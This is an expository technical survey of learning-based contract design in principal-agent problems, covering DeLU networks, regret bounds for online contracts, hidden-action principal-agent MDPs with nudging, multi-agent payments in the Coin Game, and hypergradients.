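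When the best contract pays for effort, it is usually right beside a drop in profit. Strictly inside a region, the agent strictly prefers its action to all others. If every payment is also above zero, the principal can cut each one slightly, in proportion to how likely that outcome is, and the agent will still choose the same action. The principal then gets the same work for less money, so the original contract was not the best. The principal can keep cutting until the agent is about to switch actions or a payment reaches zero.

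This is a problem for ordinary neural networks. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it is continuous, so near a jump of 0.444 it must be wrong by at least 0.222 on one side or the other.

The network replaces the jump with a steep slope, and a search for the highest predicted profit ends at the top of that slope. If the top is at a payment of 1.1, the principal overpays and earns 0.41. If it is at 0.98, the agent shirks and the principal earns 0.058. The network may fit the profit function well almost everywhere and still lead to a bad contract.

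### How a DeLU network represents a jump

Wang and colleagues designed the Discontinuous ReLU (DeLU) network in 2023 to solve this problem. For any given contract, each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and the list of these states is the activation pattern. Contracts with the same pattern form a flat-sided region in which the network is linear. The patterns thus divide the space of contracts in the same way the agent's actions do.

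An ordinary network adds one constant, the bias, to its final output for every contract. A DeLU network has a separate bias for each activation pattern, so its output can jump wherever the pattern changes. Two units are enough for the effort example:

$$\hat u(t) = -0.1\max(0,t)\; -\; 0.8\max(0,t-1)\; +\; b(\text{pattern}).$$

For payments between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and with a bias of 0.156 the output is $0.156 - 0.1t$. For payments above 1, both units are on, and with a bias of 0.6 the output is $1.4 - 0.9t$. These are the two lines of the true profit function. The first bias equals the surplus from shirking, the second equals the surplus from working, and the rest of each formula is minus the agent's payoff. Wang and colleagues prove that profit always splits this way, into a constant for each region minus a continuous, convex function.

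A second neural network takes the activation pattern as input and produces the bias. A weighted sum of the on and off values cannot produce every combination of jumps, and a lookup table would be impractical because 32 units can have more than four billion patterns.

### Training and search

The researchers train the network by drawing random contracts, recording the principal's expected profit under each, and adjusting both parts of the network to reduce the average squared error. They give the network no information about the agent's actions, costs or outcome probabilities, but they do give it exact expected profits, which a simulator can easily supply. A real principal sees one outcome at a time and would have to average many to get a single training example. Training on profits recorded with a poorly trained agent would also put the boundaries in the wrong places.

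The next step is to find the contract with the highest predicted profit. Ordinary gradient methods do not work across jumps, so the search handles one linear piece at a time, in one of two ways:

- **Linear programming.** With the activation pattern fixed, predicted profit is linear in the payments, and so is the condition that each unit stays on or off. A linear program finds the best contract in that piece, and the search keeps the best result over all pieces. If there are too many pieces to list, it covers only those that contain a sampled contract.
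- **An interior-point method.** The search starts inside a piece and follows the gradient, with a penalty that grows without limit near the edges. It then weakens the penalty in stages, so the solution can move closer to the edge. A graphics processor can run this from 50,000 starting contracts at once.

### How close the learned contracts came to the optimum

Wang and colleagues tested DeLU networks on random problems with 25, 50 or 100 outcomes and between 4 and 256 actions. They used 12 settings for the agent's costs, which varied in how closely an action's cost followed its expected value to the principal. The DeLU and ReLU networks each had one hidden layer of 32 units and trained on 50,000 contracts. The benchmark was the exact linear-programming solution, which uses costs and probabilities that the networks were not given.

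With the linear programming search, DeLU contracts did 28 percent better than those from ReLU networks and 24 percent better than the best contract in the training data. The interior-point search gave results 7.6 percent worse but took roughly 50 to 90 percent less time.

Average results ranged from 87 to 97 percent of the exact optimum across the 12 cost settings, with considerable variation between problems. The averages were lowest, at 87 to 90 percent, when an action's cost was a fixed share of its expected value, and Wang and colleagues do not establish why.

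They also checked whether the network put its jumps in the right places. For each problem, they took 50,000 contracts and tested how profit changed in 10,000 random directions from each one. If the change was non-linear in more than 20 percent of directions, they counted the contract as lying on a boundary. For most problems, the network had a boundary at over 80 percent of the contracts where the true profit function had one. Better alignment was associated with more profitable contracts. The measure ignores false boundaries that the network adds, so a high score does not rule out false peaks.

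When alignment was poor, it helped to end the interior-point search as soon as profit stopped rising. The researchers also tried forcing the first part of the network to be concave, as it should be according to the theory. This made the search faster but lowered profit on most problem sizes. They suggest that the less restricted network is easier to train.

DeLU's training and search times stayed roughly constant as problems grew, while the exact solver's time rose quickly. With more than 1,000 outcomes, DeLU found contracts at least 1.7 times as good as the best in its training data. This comparison is a weaker test than one against an exact solution, because the training contracts were random and may all be poor in such a large space.

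### Work since 2023

DeLU was the first use of deep learning to design contracts, and later researchers have adapted the idea or used other methods. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which several informed parties choose what to reveal to a decision-maker. The informed parties' payoffs also jump when the decision-maker changes action, but they are curved between jumps, while DeLU's pieces are always linear. The researchers therefore designed a more flexible discontinuous network. It led to better outcomes for the informed parties than DeLU or ReLU networks did, although these were only local equilibria, in which no party gains from a small change to its own strategy.

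Ivanov and colleagues point out that the principal's Q-function in a sequential problem jumps in the same way, and leave applying DeLU there to future work. Thoma and colleagues avoid the jumps by replacing the agents' exact equilibrium with a smoothed one, so that ordinary gradients exist almost everywhere.

### Why overpaying is the safe error in a linear contract

None of this work establishes how many trials a principal needs to find a good contract. Bounds on regret (the profit lost relative to the best fixed contract) establish this for a principal that sees only the outcome of each trial. They assume that the agent in each round immediately gives its best response.

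Small errors are easiest to handle in linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. As that share rises, the agent gives more weight to the reward relative to its own cost, so it may switch to an action worth more to the principal but never to one worth less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting the share too high by $\varepsilon$ therefore costs the principal at most $\varepsilon$, but setting it even slightly too low can make the agent switch to a worse action.

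*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this to build a simple algorithm. The principal considers only the shares $0, \varepsilon, 2\varepsilon, \ldots, 1$. In each round, the algorithm picks the share with the highest average profit so far, plus a bonus for shares it has rarely tried. Some share on the list equals the best share or exceeds it by less than $\varepsilon$, so restricting the choice to the list lowers profit by at most $\varepsilon$ per round.

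A finer list reduces that loss but takes longer to explore. Over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is about

$$T\varepsilon + \sqrt{T/\varepsilon}.$$

The two terms balance when $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. No algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent in the worst case, and the result does not depend on the number of outcomes.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tried a search of this kind in a task with mathematics problems and two sizes of Llama language model. Over 3,000 episodes, the principal chose among 21 shares and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. The agent was already trained and stayed fixed during the search, as the theory assumes.

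### Why general contracts have fewer safe errors

With a separate payment for each outcome, overpaying can be as harmful as underpaying. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the best contract pays 3 for the top outcome only, which leaves the agent indifferent between moderate and high effort and earns the principal 3.5. If the principal also pays 0.01 for the middle outcome, the agent switches to moderate effort, because moderate effort leads to that outcome half the time and high effort only one time in six. The principal's profit then falls to about 2.5.

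The principal can still change the contract safely in one direction, by moving every payment slightly towards the outcome's value to the principal. A 1 percent move changes the payments from 0, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent now strictly prefers high effort, and profit falls by only 1 percent, to 3.465. This works in general because the added payment gives the agent a small share of the principal's remaining profit. If the agent switches actions, the new action would have earned the principal at least as much under the old contract.

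Raising the agent's share in a linear contract moves it in a safe direction, so overpaying is always safe there. In a general contract, a small change may go in an unsafe direction. Zhu and colleagues show that profit cannot fall much within a narrow cone around the safe direction. They cover the space of contracts with such cones and run the same kind of trial-and-error algorithm on the resulting list of contracts. With $m$ outcomes, the algorithm's regret is at most of order $T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, ignoring logarithms.

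### The cost of each additional outcome

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that the best possible regret grows as $T^{m/(m+1)}$, again ignoring logarithms. For two outcomes, the exponent is 2/3, down from Zhu and colleagues' 4/5 and the same as for linear contracts.

Adding the same amount to every payment does not change the agent's incentives, so only the $m-1$ differences between payments matter. The algorithm describes each contract by adding the outcome probabilities it produces to these differences. In the effort example, the new coordinate is the payment plus the probability of the good outcome, so a payment of 0.99 gives $0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09$ and a payment of 1.00 gives $1.00 + 0.9 = 1.90$. The payments differ by only 0.01, but the coordinates differ by 0.81 because the agent behaves differently. Contracts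 that are close in the new coordinates always have similar profits, so a regular grid works.

The principal does not know the outcome probabilities in advance, so for each grid point the algorithm adjusts the payments after each trial until the payments and observed outcomes together match that point. A second procedure selects the next grid point based on profits so far.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and a grid resolution of 0.1, there are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ points, so the algorithm is mainly a proof of what is possible. The matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. In the hard problems, one action costs the agent slightly less than it otherwise would, and the agent takes it only under a small set of contracts. The principal has to search a huge number of possible sets to find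 the right one.

Ai and colleagues also found an error in Zhu and colleagues' earlier lower bound. The proof holds for two outcomes but fails for more, because it adds up the agent's losses across outcomes incorrectly. With ten outcomes, halving the average regret per round takes about 2,000 times as many rounds in the worst case, not 4,000 times as many, as the earlier bound implied.

### What makes learning easier

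Zhu and colleagues' hard problems need a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, show that the principal can do much better when the agent has few actions. Their algorithm maps the regions where the agent's behaviour stays the same:

1. Post one contract many times and estimate how often each outcome occurs.
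2. Treat contracts that produce similar outcome frequencies as leading to the same action.
3. Locate the boundary between two actions by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a contract on one side and a contract on the other. If a new action appears, start the mapping again.
4. Once the regions cover the whole space, solve a linear program in each and choose the best contract.
5. Move the payments slightly towards the outcomes' values, in case the estimated boundary is a little off.

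The last step is the safe move described above, which gives up some profit to protect against a large loss. Extra payments can also guard against deviation in sequential problems. The method requires a cap on payments, because without one the best contract might depend on a payment larger than any the principal has tried.

Regret grows as $T^{4/5}$ when the number of actions is fixed, whatever the number of outcomes. But the bound also has a factor equal to the number of outcomes raised to the power of the number of actions. With ten outcomes, that factor is 1,000 for three actions and ten billion for ten actions.

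Learning can be faster still when the agent has only two actions. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study agents whose private type is a single number. Over $T$ rounds, the best possible regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if an adversary can choose a new type each round, and of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the type is hidden but fixed. When the type is fixed, the principal estimates it by a binary search that allows for random outcomes, then commits to a contract with a safety margin.

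The table compares these results. The last column gives the increase in rounds needed to halve the average regret under each bound.

| Setting | Source | Total regret over $T$ rounds | Increase in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contracts | Zhu and colleagues | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |
| General contracts, 2 outcomes | Ai and colleagues | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |
| General contracts, 10 outcomes | Ai and colleagues | $T^{10/11}$ | about 2,000 times |
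| Small fixed number of actions | Bacchiocchi and colleagues | at most $T^{4/5}$ | 32 times |
| Two actions, one fixed hidden type | Poiani and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | 4 times |

DeLU's good results on problems with 100 outcomes are consistent with the worst-case bounds. DeLU learned from exact profits instead of single random outcomes, and its test problems had at most 256 actions and were random rather than designed to make the best contract hard to find.

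The jumps depend partly on how researchers model effort. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, argues that a continuous scale of effort is often more natural for learning problems than a list of separate actions. If the agent's cost curves upwards fast enough compared with the effect of effort on outcomes, a small change in pay causes only a small change in effort, and profit has no jumps. This holds at least for contracts that never pay less for a better outcome. Standard algorithms for continuous functions then apply directly.

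Zuo also shows that, if all agents are identical and extra effort brings diminishing returns, the principal can learn their costs and outcome probabilities by offering only linear contracts. It can then compute a nearly optimal general contract after only polynomially many trials. In the effort example, profit jumps at a payment of 1 because the agent can only work or shirk. If the agent could work slightly less hard, and its costs met Zuo's condition, a payment of 0.99 would reduce the principal's profit only slightly.

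## Contracts over many steps and for several agents

A payment just large enough to motivate an agent in a single period may be too large or too small when the work continues. The agent also considers what each outcome today will let it earn later, so every later contract changes the smallest payment that motivates effort today. Ivanov and colleagues developed a learning method for such problems and tested it first with one agent and then with two.

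### A contract in every state

Their model, the hidden-action principal-agent MDP, places a one-period contract problem in each state of an MDP. A step runs as follows:

1. The principal observes the state $s$ and offers a contract $b$, which promises a payment $b(o) \ge 0$ for each outcome $o$.
2. The agent sees the state and the contract and chooses an action $a$, which may be costly.
3. An outcome occurs, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. The principal sees the outcome but not the action.
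4. The principal receives the outcome's value and pays $b(o)$. The next state depends on the current state and the outcome.

The action affects the next state only through the outcome, so observing the next state gives the principal no further information about the agent's effort. Each player maximises its own total payoff over a fixed number of steps. The principal's policy $\rho$ gives a contract for each state. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives an action for each combination of state and contract, including contracts the principal never offers.

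The method looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game.

### Solving the two problems in turn

While one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with any policy for the principal, such as paying nothing.
2. Find the agent's best response to every possible contract in every state, assuming that the principal will follow its current policy from the next step on.
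3. Find the principal's best policy against those responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the principal's policy stops changing.

A variation on the effort example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the project lasts two periods but ends early if the first outcome is bad. In the first round, the principal's initial policy pays nothing, so the agent expects no gain from the second period and needs a payment of 1 to work in either. The principal sets both payments to 1, which is right for the second period but too much for the first. The second period now gives the agent 0.1 and the principal 0.5. In the second round, the agent counts the further 0.1 that follows a good first outcome, so it will work in the first period for 0.9. The principal lowers the first payment to 0.9, which completes the equilibrium.

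The same reasoning works for any number of steps. The contracts for the last step are correct after one round, because nothing follows that could affect the agent's response. In the second round, the agent's responses one step earlier take those contracts into account, so the principal's contracts for that step become correct too. Each further round corrects the contracts for one more step. If the steps run from 0 to $T$, the algorithm finishes in at most $T+1$ rounds.

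The algorithm therefore performs backward induction without going through the steps in order. It updates every state in every round, so reinforcement learning can replace an exact solver. The argument relies on the agent having a response to every contract. Otherwise, its policy would be out of date as soon as the principal changed an offer.

Training against an agent that responds instantly can fail to find the best commitment, as in the tit-for-tat example. Ivanov and colleagues point out that this training still converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which does not depend on threats.

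They also state that every round shrinks the largest error in the principal's Q-function, which would make it fairly safe to stop early. The proof is doubtful because it treats taking a maximum as a linear operation and relies on a theorem that guarantees such shrinking only under some measure of distance, which need not be the largest error. The induction argument supports the weaker claim that after $k$ rounds the contracts for the last $k$ steps are right.

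Without a last step, the algorithm can cycle forever. In an example by Ivanov and colleagues, the agent can exert effort in state 1 at a cost of 1, which usually moves the process to state 2 and earns the principal 1.5. If the principal's current policy pays nothing anywhere, a payment of 1.25 is enough to induce effort, so the principal offers that in state 1. Now state 1 is the only place where the agent can earn anything, and it would need 1.652 to be willing to leave. This is too expensive for the principal, who goes back to paying nothing, and the cycle repeats.

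### Two Q-functions and a linear program

There are infinitely many contracts, so the agent cannot learn a separate response to each. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this by separating the immediate payment from everything else. The truncated Q-function is what the agent expects from an action, apart from the payment in the current step:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q\big((s',\rho(s')),a'\big)\big].$$

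Here $r(s,a)$ is the agent's own reward, usually minus the cost of the action, and $Q$ is its full Q-function, which includes payments. Under a contract $b$, the agent's full value for action $a$ is $\bar Q(s,a)$ plus the expected payment, so one number per action is enough to predict the agent's response to any contract.

The principal has a matching function. The contractual Q-function $q(s,a)$ is the most that the principal can earn from state $s$ onwards if it induces action $a$ now. To find the contract that does this, the principal solves

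$$\min_{b \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \mid s,a}[b(o)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{o \mid s,a}[b(o)] + \bar Q(s,a)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{o \mid s,a'}[b(o)] + \bar Q(s,a') \ \text{ for every } a'.$$

This is the linear program from the one-period model, with the truncated Q-value replacing the negative of the cost. The principal computes $q(s,a)$ for each action, picks the action with the highest value, and offers the corresponding contract.

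In the project that ends after a bad outcome, the truncated Q-value in the first period is $-0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.71$ for working and $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for shirking. The linear program requires $0.9t - 0.71 \ge 0.1t + 0.01$, so the payment $t$ must be at least 0.9. The contractual Q-value is then 1.04 for working and about 0.21 for shirking, so the principal induces work.

Q-learning can estimate both functions from samples, with neural networks when there are many states. The linear program also needs the outcome probabilities, which a classifier can learn from observed outcomes. More seriously, training requires access to the agent's truncated Q-values. A simulator can provide these values, but an independent agent would have no reason to reveal them. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train the principal with full access, then test its finished policy on separate agents whose Q-values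 the principal cannot access.

### What giving up commitment costs

In their own two-period example, the project continues after either outcome, and the second period is the same as the first. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the principal pays 1 for a good outcome in the second period, whatever happened in the first. The agent expects to earn 0.1 in the second period regardless of the first outcome, so these future earnings don't affect its first-period choice, and the principal has to pay 1 for a good outcome then too. Over both periods, the principal expects to earn 1.0 (0.5 per period) and the agent 0.2.

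Now suppose the principal can commit to paying nothing in the second period if the first outcome is bad. The agent then has 0.1 to lose, so it will work in the first period for 0.9. This saves the principal 0.09 on average. But an agent that works still gets a bad outcome one time in ten. It then shirks in the second period, and the principal earns 0.156 instead of 0.5, an average loss of about 0.034. The principal's total profit rises to 1.056.

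Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 for this case. They count the second period as worth nothing to the principal after a bad first outcome. But even a shirking agent produces a good outcome one time in ten, and including this would add $0.1 \times 0.156$, or about 0.016, to their figure.

The principal loses about 5 percent of its profit in this example by giving up commitment. The agent's payoff doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and their combined payoff rises from 1.156 to 1.2. The threat wastes some of the surplus because it punishes an agent that worked but was unlucky. The threat is also hard to believe, since after a bad outcome the principal would make more than three times as much by breaking its word and paying 1. Ivanov and colleagues add that learning agents make mistakes and try things out, so under a threat they would often end up in the punished state, where both sides lose.

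The threat works only because hidden effort lets the agent earn more than its costs. If the principal could observe effort, it would pay exactly 0.8 each time, and the agent would have no surplus to lose. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the principal observes actions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is always also a Stackelberg equilibrium. In that case, their algorithm needs only one round if the principal starts by paying nothing.

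### Promises, lotteries and early termination

In the two-period example, the state records the first outcome, so the principal can carry out the threat by looking at the state. If both outcomes led to the same state, the principal would have to remember the first outcome to punish a bad one. With a policy based on the state alone, profit would fall back to 1.0.

The method of Bollini and colleagues uses the promised payoff as this memory. The state and the current promise determine the contract the principal offers, the action it recommends, and the payoff it promises in each possible next state. The agent's expected payment minus its cost, plus the average of the next promises, must equal the current promise. In the example, the principal starts with a promise of 0.1, then promises another 0.1 after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one.

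The principal can also draw the contract by lottery before the agent acts, which can raise its earnings. Suppose the principal has promised the agent 0.05 for the last period of the effort example. Without a lottery, the cheapest way to keep the promise is to pay an average of 0.05 to an agent that shirks, which leaves the principal about 0.106. With a lottery, the principal can toss a fair coin to choose between a contract that pays 1 for a good outcome and one that pays nothing. The agent still expects 0.05, but it now works half the time, and the principal earns 0.328.

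The algorithm works backward from the last step over a grid of possible promises. Because it rounds promises to the grid, the resulting policy earns at least the optimal profit if the agent follows the recommendations, but the agent may still gain a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. To remove this gain, the principal moves each payment a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the way towards its own reward, as in one-period contracts, and then updates its recommendations and promises. With $H$ steps, this lowers the principal's profit by at most $(H+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the principal can earn up to 1 per step, the loss over ten steps with a deviation gain of 0.0001 is at most 0.11.

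The principal may also commit to stopping the work. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies two-stage projects in which the principal earns nothing until the end but sees an intermediate result. In one example, preparing for a midterm presentation costs a student 1.8 and gives a 90 percent chance of passing. A student who passes will, without further effort, finish a program worth 5 to the teacher. One who fails and makes no further effort has a 10 percent chance of finishing it.

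The best contract that pays only for the finished program offers 2.22 and earns the teacher 2.53. Paying 2 for passing the midterm and nothing at the end earns the teacher 2.75, because the midterm is better evidence of preparation than the final result.

An intermediate result can reveal how much effort the agent has made, how promising the project now is, or both. Zhang and Fang show that halfway payments help only when the result reveals something about effort. Terminating unpromising projects can raise profit considerably even if the first stage is pure luck. Neither halfway payments nor termination is better in every case.

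### Errors and nudging

As in the one-period problem, the cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and another, so small errors in the learned Q-values can make the agent switch and leave the principal much worse off. Errors also accumulate over many steps, because the values at each step depend on estimates for all later steps.

Ivanov and colleagues guard against this by adding small extra payments, a method they call nudging. They require the recommended action to be better than any other by a margin equal to twice the largest possible error in the agent's learned values. An agent that responds perfectly will then follow every recommendation.

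Suppose the errors at step $h$ are at most $\delta_h$ for the principal's Q-function and $\varepsilon_h$ for the agent's. The accumulated error in the agent's values is $E_h = \sum_{k=h}^{T} \gamma^{k-h}\varepsilon_k$. With nudging, the principal's profit $u$ satisfies

$$u\ \ge\ u^* - 2\sum_{h=0}^{T}\gamma^h\delta_h - \frac{2}{d_{\min}}\sum_{h=0}^{T}\gamma^h E_h ,$$

where $u^*$ is the profit in the exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. The number $d_{\min}$ measures how well outcomes distinguish actions. The bound assumes that every action has some outcome that it makes more likely than any other action does, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest such difference in probability.

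In the effort example, $d_{\min}$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the agent's values in the last period may be off by 0.01, the margin is 0.02 and the payment rises from 1 to 1.025. This costs the principal 0.0225 on average, much less than the drop of 0.444 it avoids.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ten periods, no discounting and an error of up to 0.01 per step for each player, the bound allows a loss of 1.575 out of an optimal profit of 5. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose, so experiments are a better guide to typical losses.

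### Random game trees

The first experiment used decision trees with ten levels and 1,023 states. In each state, the agent chooses between a free action and a costly one, with the same chances of a good outcome as in the effort example. The outcome determines which branch comes next. The costs and the values of good outcomes vary randomly between states. Dynamic programming gives the exact equilibrium, in which the principal induces the costly action in about 60 percent of states.

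Ivanov and colleagues trained networks for the principal and the agent five times on each of three such trees. To save time, they updated both players together instead of fully solving one player's problem before turning to the other's. They then measured the principal's profit against an agent that always gave its exact best response.

The principal's profit was within 1 to 2 percent of the optimum without any nudging, even though a small underpayment can cost the principal a lot. The principal recommended the right action in only about 90 percent of states. The researchers suggest that most of the mistakes were in states that the agent rarely reached, or where both actions were worth about the same. Each run visits only ten of the 1,023 states, so many mistakes have little effect. The agent's payoff was less accurate in relative terms and could be above or below its equilibrium value.

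The experiment fairly tests whether the algorithm approximates an equilibrium over many steps. It is easy in other ways, because it has only two actions and two outcomes, and outcomes reveal effort equally well in every state.

### Paying several agents

With several agents, the principal offers each one a contract whose payments depend on what all of them do. Ivanov and colleagues assume the principal can see the agents' actions, so this part of their work does not involve hidden effort. The new difficulty is that the agents may settle on an equilibrium the principal did not intend.

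They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one agent's payoff, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate, with no payment | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, with 1 extra if both cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate, with 2 extra as well if the other defects | 4 | 2 |

A payment of 1 to each agent when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and agents that learn independently may end up there. If the principal also promises 2 to an agent that cooperates alone, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. The principal does not pay the 2 when both agents cooperate, so the promise adds no cost in that case.

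In a game with many steps, payments with this property would have to depend on everything the other agents might do later, which is too much to learn. The researchers therefore simplify training by having each agent either follow the principal's recommendations for a whole episode or ignore them and act selfishly. The principal pays an agent what it gives up by following a recommendation instead of taking its best alternative.

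### The Coin Game

The main test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The agents' combined reward, which Ivanov and colleagues call social welfare, is highest when each agent collects only its own colour, but selfish agents collect both. The principal wants to maximise social welfare with small payments.

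On a 7 by 7 grid with 50 steps per episode, the trained principal's recommendations produced about as much welfare as fully cooperative agents, with payments of just over 30 percent of that welfare. An exact best response is impossible to compute in a game of this size, so the researchers trained new agents from scratch. These agents learned independently, saw the recommendations, and were paid for following them. They did so in 80 to 90 percent of states, and welfare and payments stayed close to their training values.

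For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler scheme, adapted from work by Phillip Christoffersen and co-authors, that pays each agent a constant share of the other's reward. With the same budget, it produced much less welfare. It paid too much in some states and too little in others, where the agents went back to taking each other's coins.

The researchers also checked whether an agent could gain by deviating. They fixed one agent's policy and compared what the other earned from its own learned policy with what it would have earned by following the recommendations. The ratio stayed around 1 on average. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but the test covers only deviations that the agents learned.

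A smaller version of the game gave worse results. On a 3 by 3 grid with 20 steps, the principal again estimated that about 30 percent of welfare would be enough. But the new agents did not reach the best welfare, and the learned contracts did no better than the constant share. The agents found policies that earned them 5 to 10 percent more than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that their simplified model of how agents deviate was the cause.

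Nudging, which increased the principal's payments by 10 percent of social welfare, solved the problem. Total welfare reached the cooperative level, the gain from deviating disappeared, and compliance rose from about 80 to about 90 percent. The constant-share scheme still fell short after the same increase. The problem appeared only with new agents, so results from training alone would not have shown it.

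The principal in the Coin Game can tailor its payments to each agent. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies a related game in which agents have hidden types and a contract bases payments on the reward obtained.

### Learning the environment with guarantees

Ivanov and colleagues train by simulation and do not count what the principal loses while it learns. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same model but bound those losses. In each of many episodes, the principal meets an agent and pays it according to the next state. The agent is far-sighted, so it may accept a lower payoff now to reach a state where it can earn more.

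For a known environment, they give backward-induction equations. These equations do not always give the best policy to which the principal can commit at the start of an episode, although the paper describes the result that way. In the two-period example, the equations give the subgame-perfect profit of 1.0, while the threat earns 1.056. Bollini and colleagues classify the approach as a method for finding subgame-perfect equilibria, and the method's regret bounds make most sense relative to that benchmark.

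In the one-step case, the principal can start from rough contracts known to induce each action. It uses them for about $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ rounds to estimate the outcome probabilities, then works out the differences in cost between actions and settles on one contract. This gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. If the principal knows the agent's costs, it can learn how the actions' outcomes differ by testing contracts near the point where the agent switches actions, and regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$.

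Wu and colleagues extend the $\sqrt{T}$ result to many steps. The principal tests contracts at one step while holding all later contracts fixed, so that the agent's future prospects stay the same. It also offers large payments for reaching the state it wants to study. It then computes contracts with a bonus for poorly understood actions and, much like a nudge, a safety margin in the incentive constraints.

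One way to do this last computation needs fewer episodes but takes too much computing time for large problems. The other is fast, but its regret bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a single method can avoid both drawbacks.

These exponents do not increase with the number of outcomes, unlike those in the worst-case bounds for general one-period contracts, but the assumptions are stronger. The principal sees the agent's action after each step but cannot base payments on it, and each action must be clearly distinguishable by its outcomes. The agent must also know the environment and respond to each episode's contracts as if it would never return. This last assumption may suit a platform with many small suppliers, but an agent that expects to return could behave badly on purpose to get better contracts later. *Microeconomic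 Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes recent research on agents that manipulate a learning principal in this way.

### Learning what the agent believes

An agent may also be wrong about the environment, and the principal may not know what it believes. The method of Yılmaz and colleagues starts from a list of candidate beliefs and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one candidate at random, in proportion to its current probability.
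2. Compute the best contracts for an agent with those beliefs.
3. Offer the contracts and record the agent's actions.
4. Raise the probability of candidates that would have led to those actions, and lower the rest.

Only the agent's actions reveal its beliefs, because the states change according to the true probabilities whatever the agent believes. The principal must therefore observe the actions, and must also know their costs.

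The researchers tested this on random problems with five states, three actions and 300 candidates, over 200 episodes. The principal identified the agent's beliefs when each episode had three steps, but sometimes failed when it had only one, because the agent rarely visited some states or took some actions. When the list did not include the agent's true beliefs, the probabilities never settled on one candidate, though losses were smaller when the list had candidates closer to those beliefs.

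Candidates closer to the truth did not reliably give the principal a higher profit. Some small errors in the estimated beliefs were expensive, while some larger ones did little harm, as expected, since an error's effect depends on whether it changes the agent's choice. The contracts had no safety margin that might have prevented such losses, and the method has no theoretical guarantee.

### Searching over a few contract terms

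All of these methods compute a separate contract for every state. A principal that has only a few terms to set can instead treat the whole system as a black box. It picks the terms, lets the agents learn, and measures the outcome. But every trial requires a complete training run for all the agents, and the results are noisy.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of trials low. Its method, constrained Pareto maximum entropy search (cPMES), fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict both the principal's return and whether every agent would earn enough to take part. cPMES then picks the next trial to learn as much as possible about the trade-off between the two.

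They tested it on Clean-up, a game in which five agents harvest a shared resource. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvesters. They ran the search with five random seeds, using 20 trials per seed. The best design recruited all five cleaners and set the tax parameter at 0.04. The average harvester earned 49.96, compared with 30.27 without cleaners, and the average cleaner earned 0.28, just above the required minimum of zero.

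Recruiting cleaners clearly helped, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the search method, because the researchers compared the result with having no cleaners rather than with a simpler search over the same two terms. The best number of cleaners was also the largest allowed, so a larger team might have done better. The method also relies on training to produce the agents' best responses, so a design may look good only because the agents have not yet learned to exploit it.

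## Differentiating through the agents' response

A black-box search gets one number from each training run, the principal's payoff. A derivative is more informative because it gives the effect of every term of the contract on that payoff at once. To be correct, it has to include how the agents' behaviour changes with the contract.

Write $x$ for the terms the principal sets, $y^*(x)$ for the agents' response and $J(x,y)$ for the principal's payoff. The total derivative is

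$$\frac{d}{dx}J\big(x,y^*(x)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the rules while the agents' behaviour stays the same, and the second is the effect of the resulting change in their behaviour. Researchers often call the whole expression a hypergradient.

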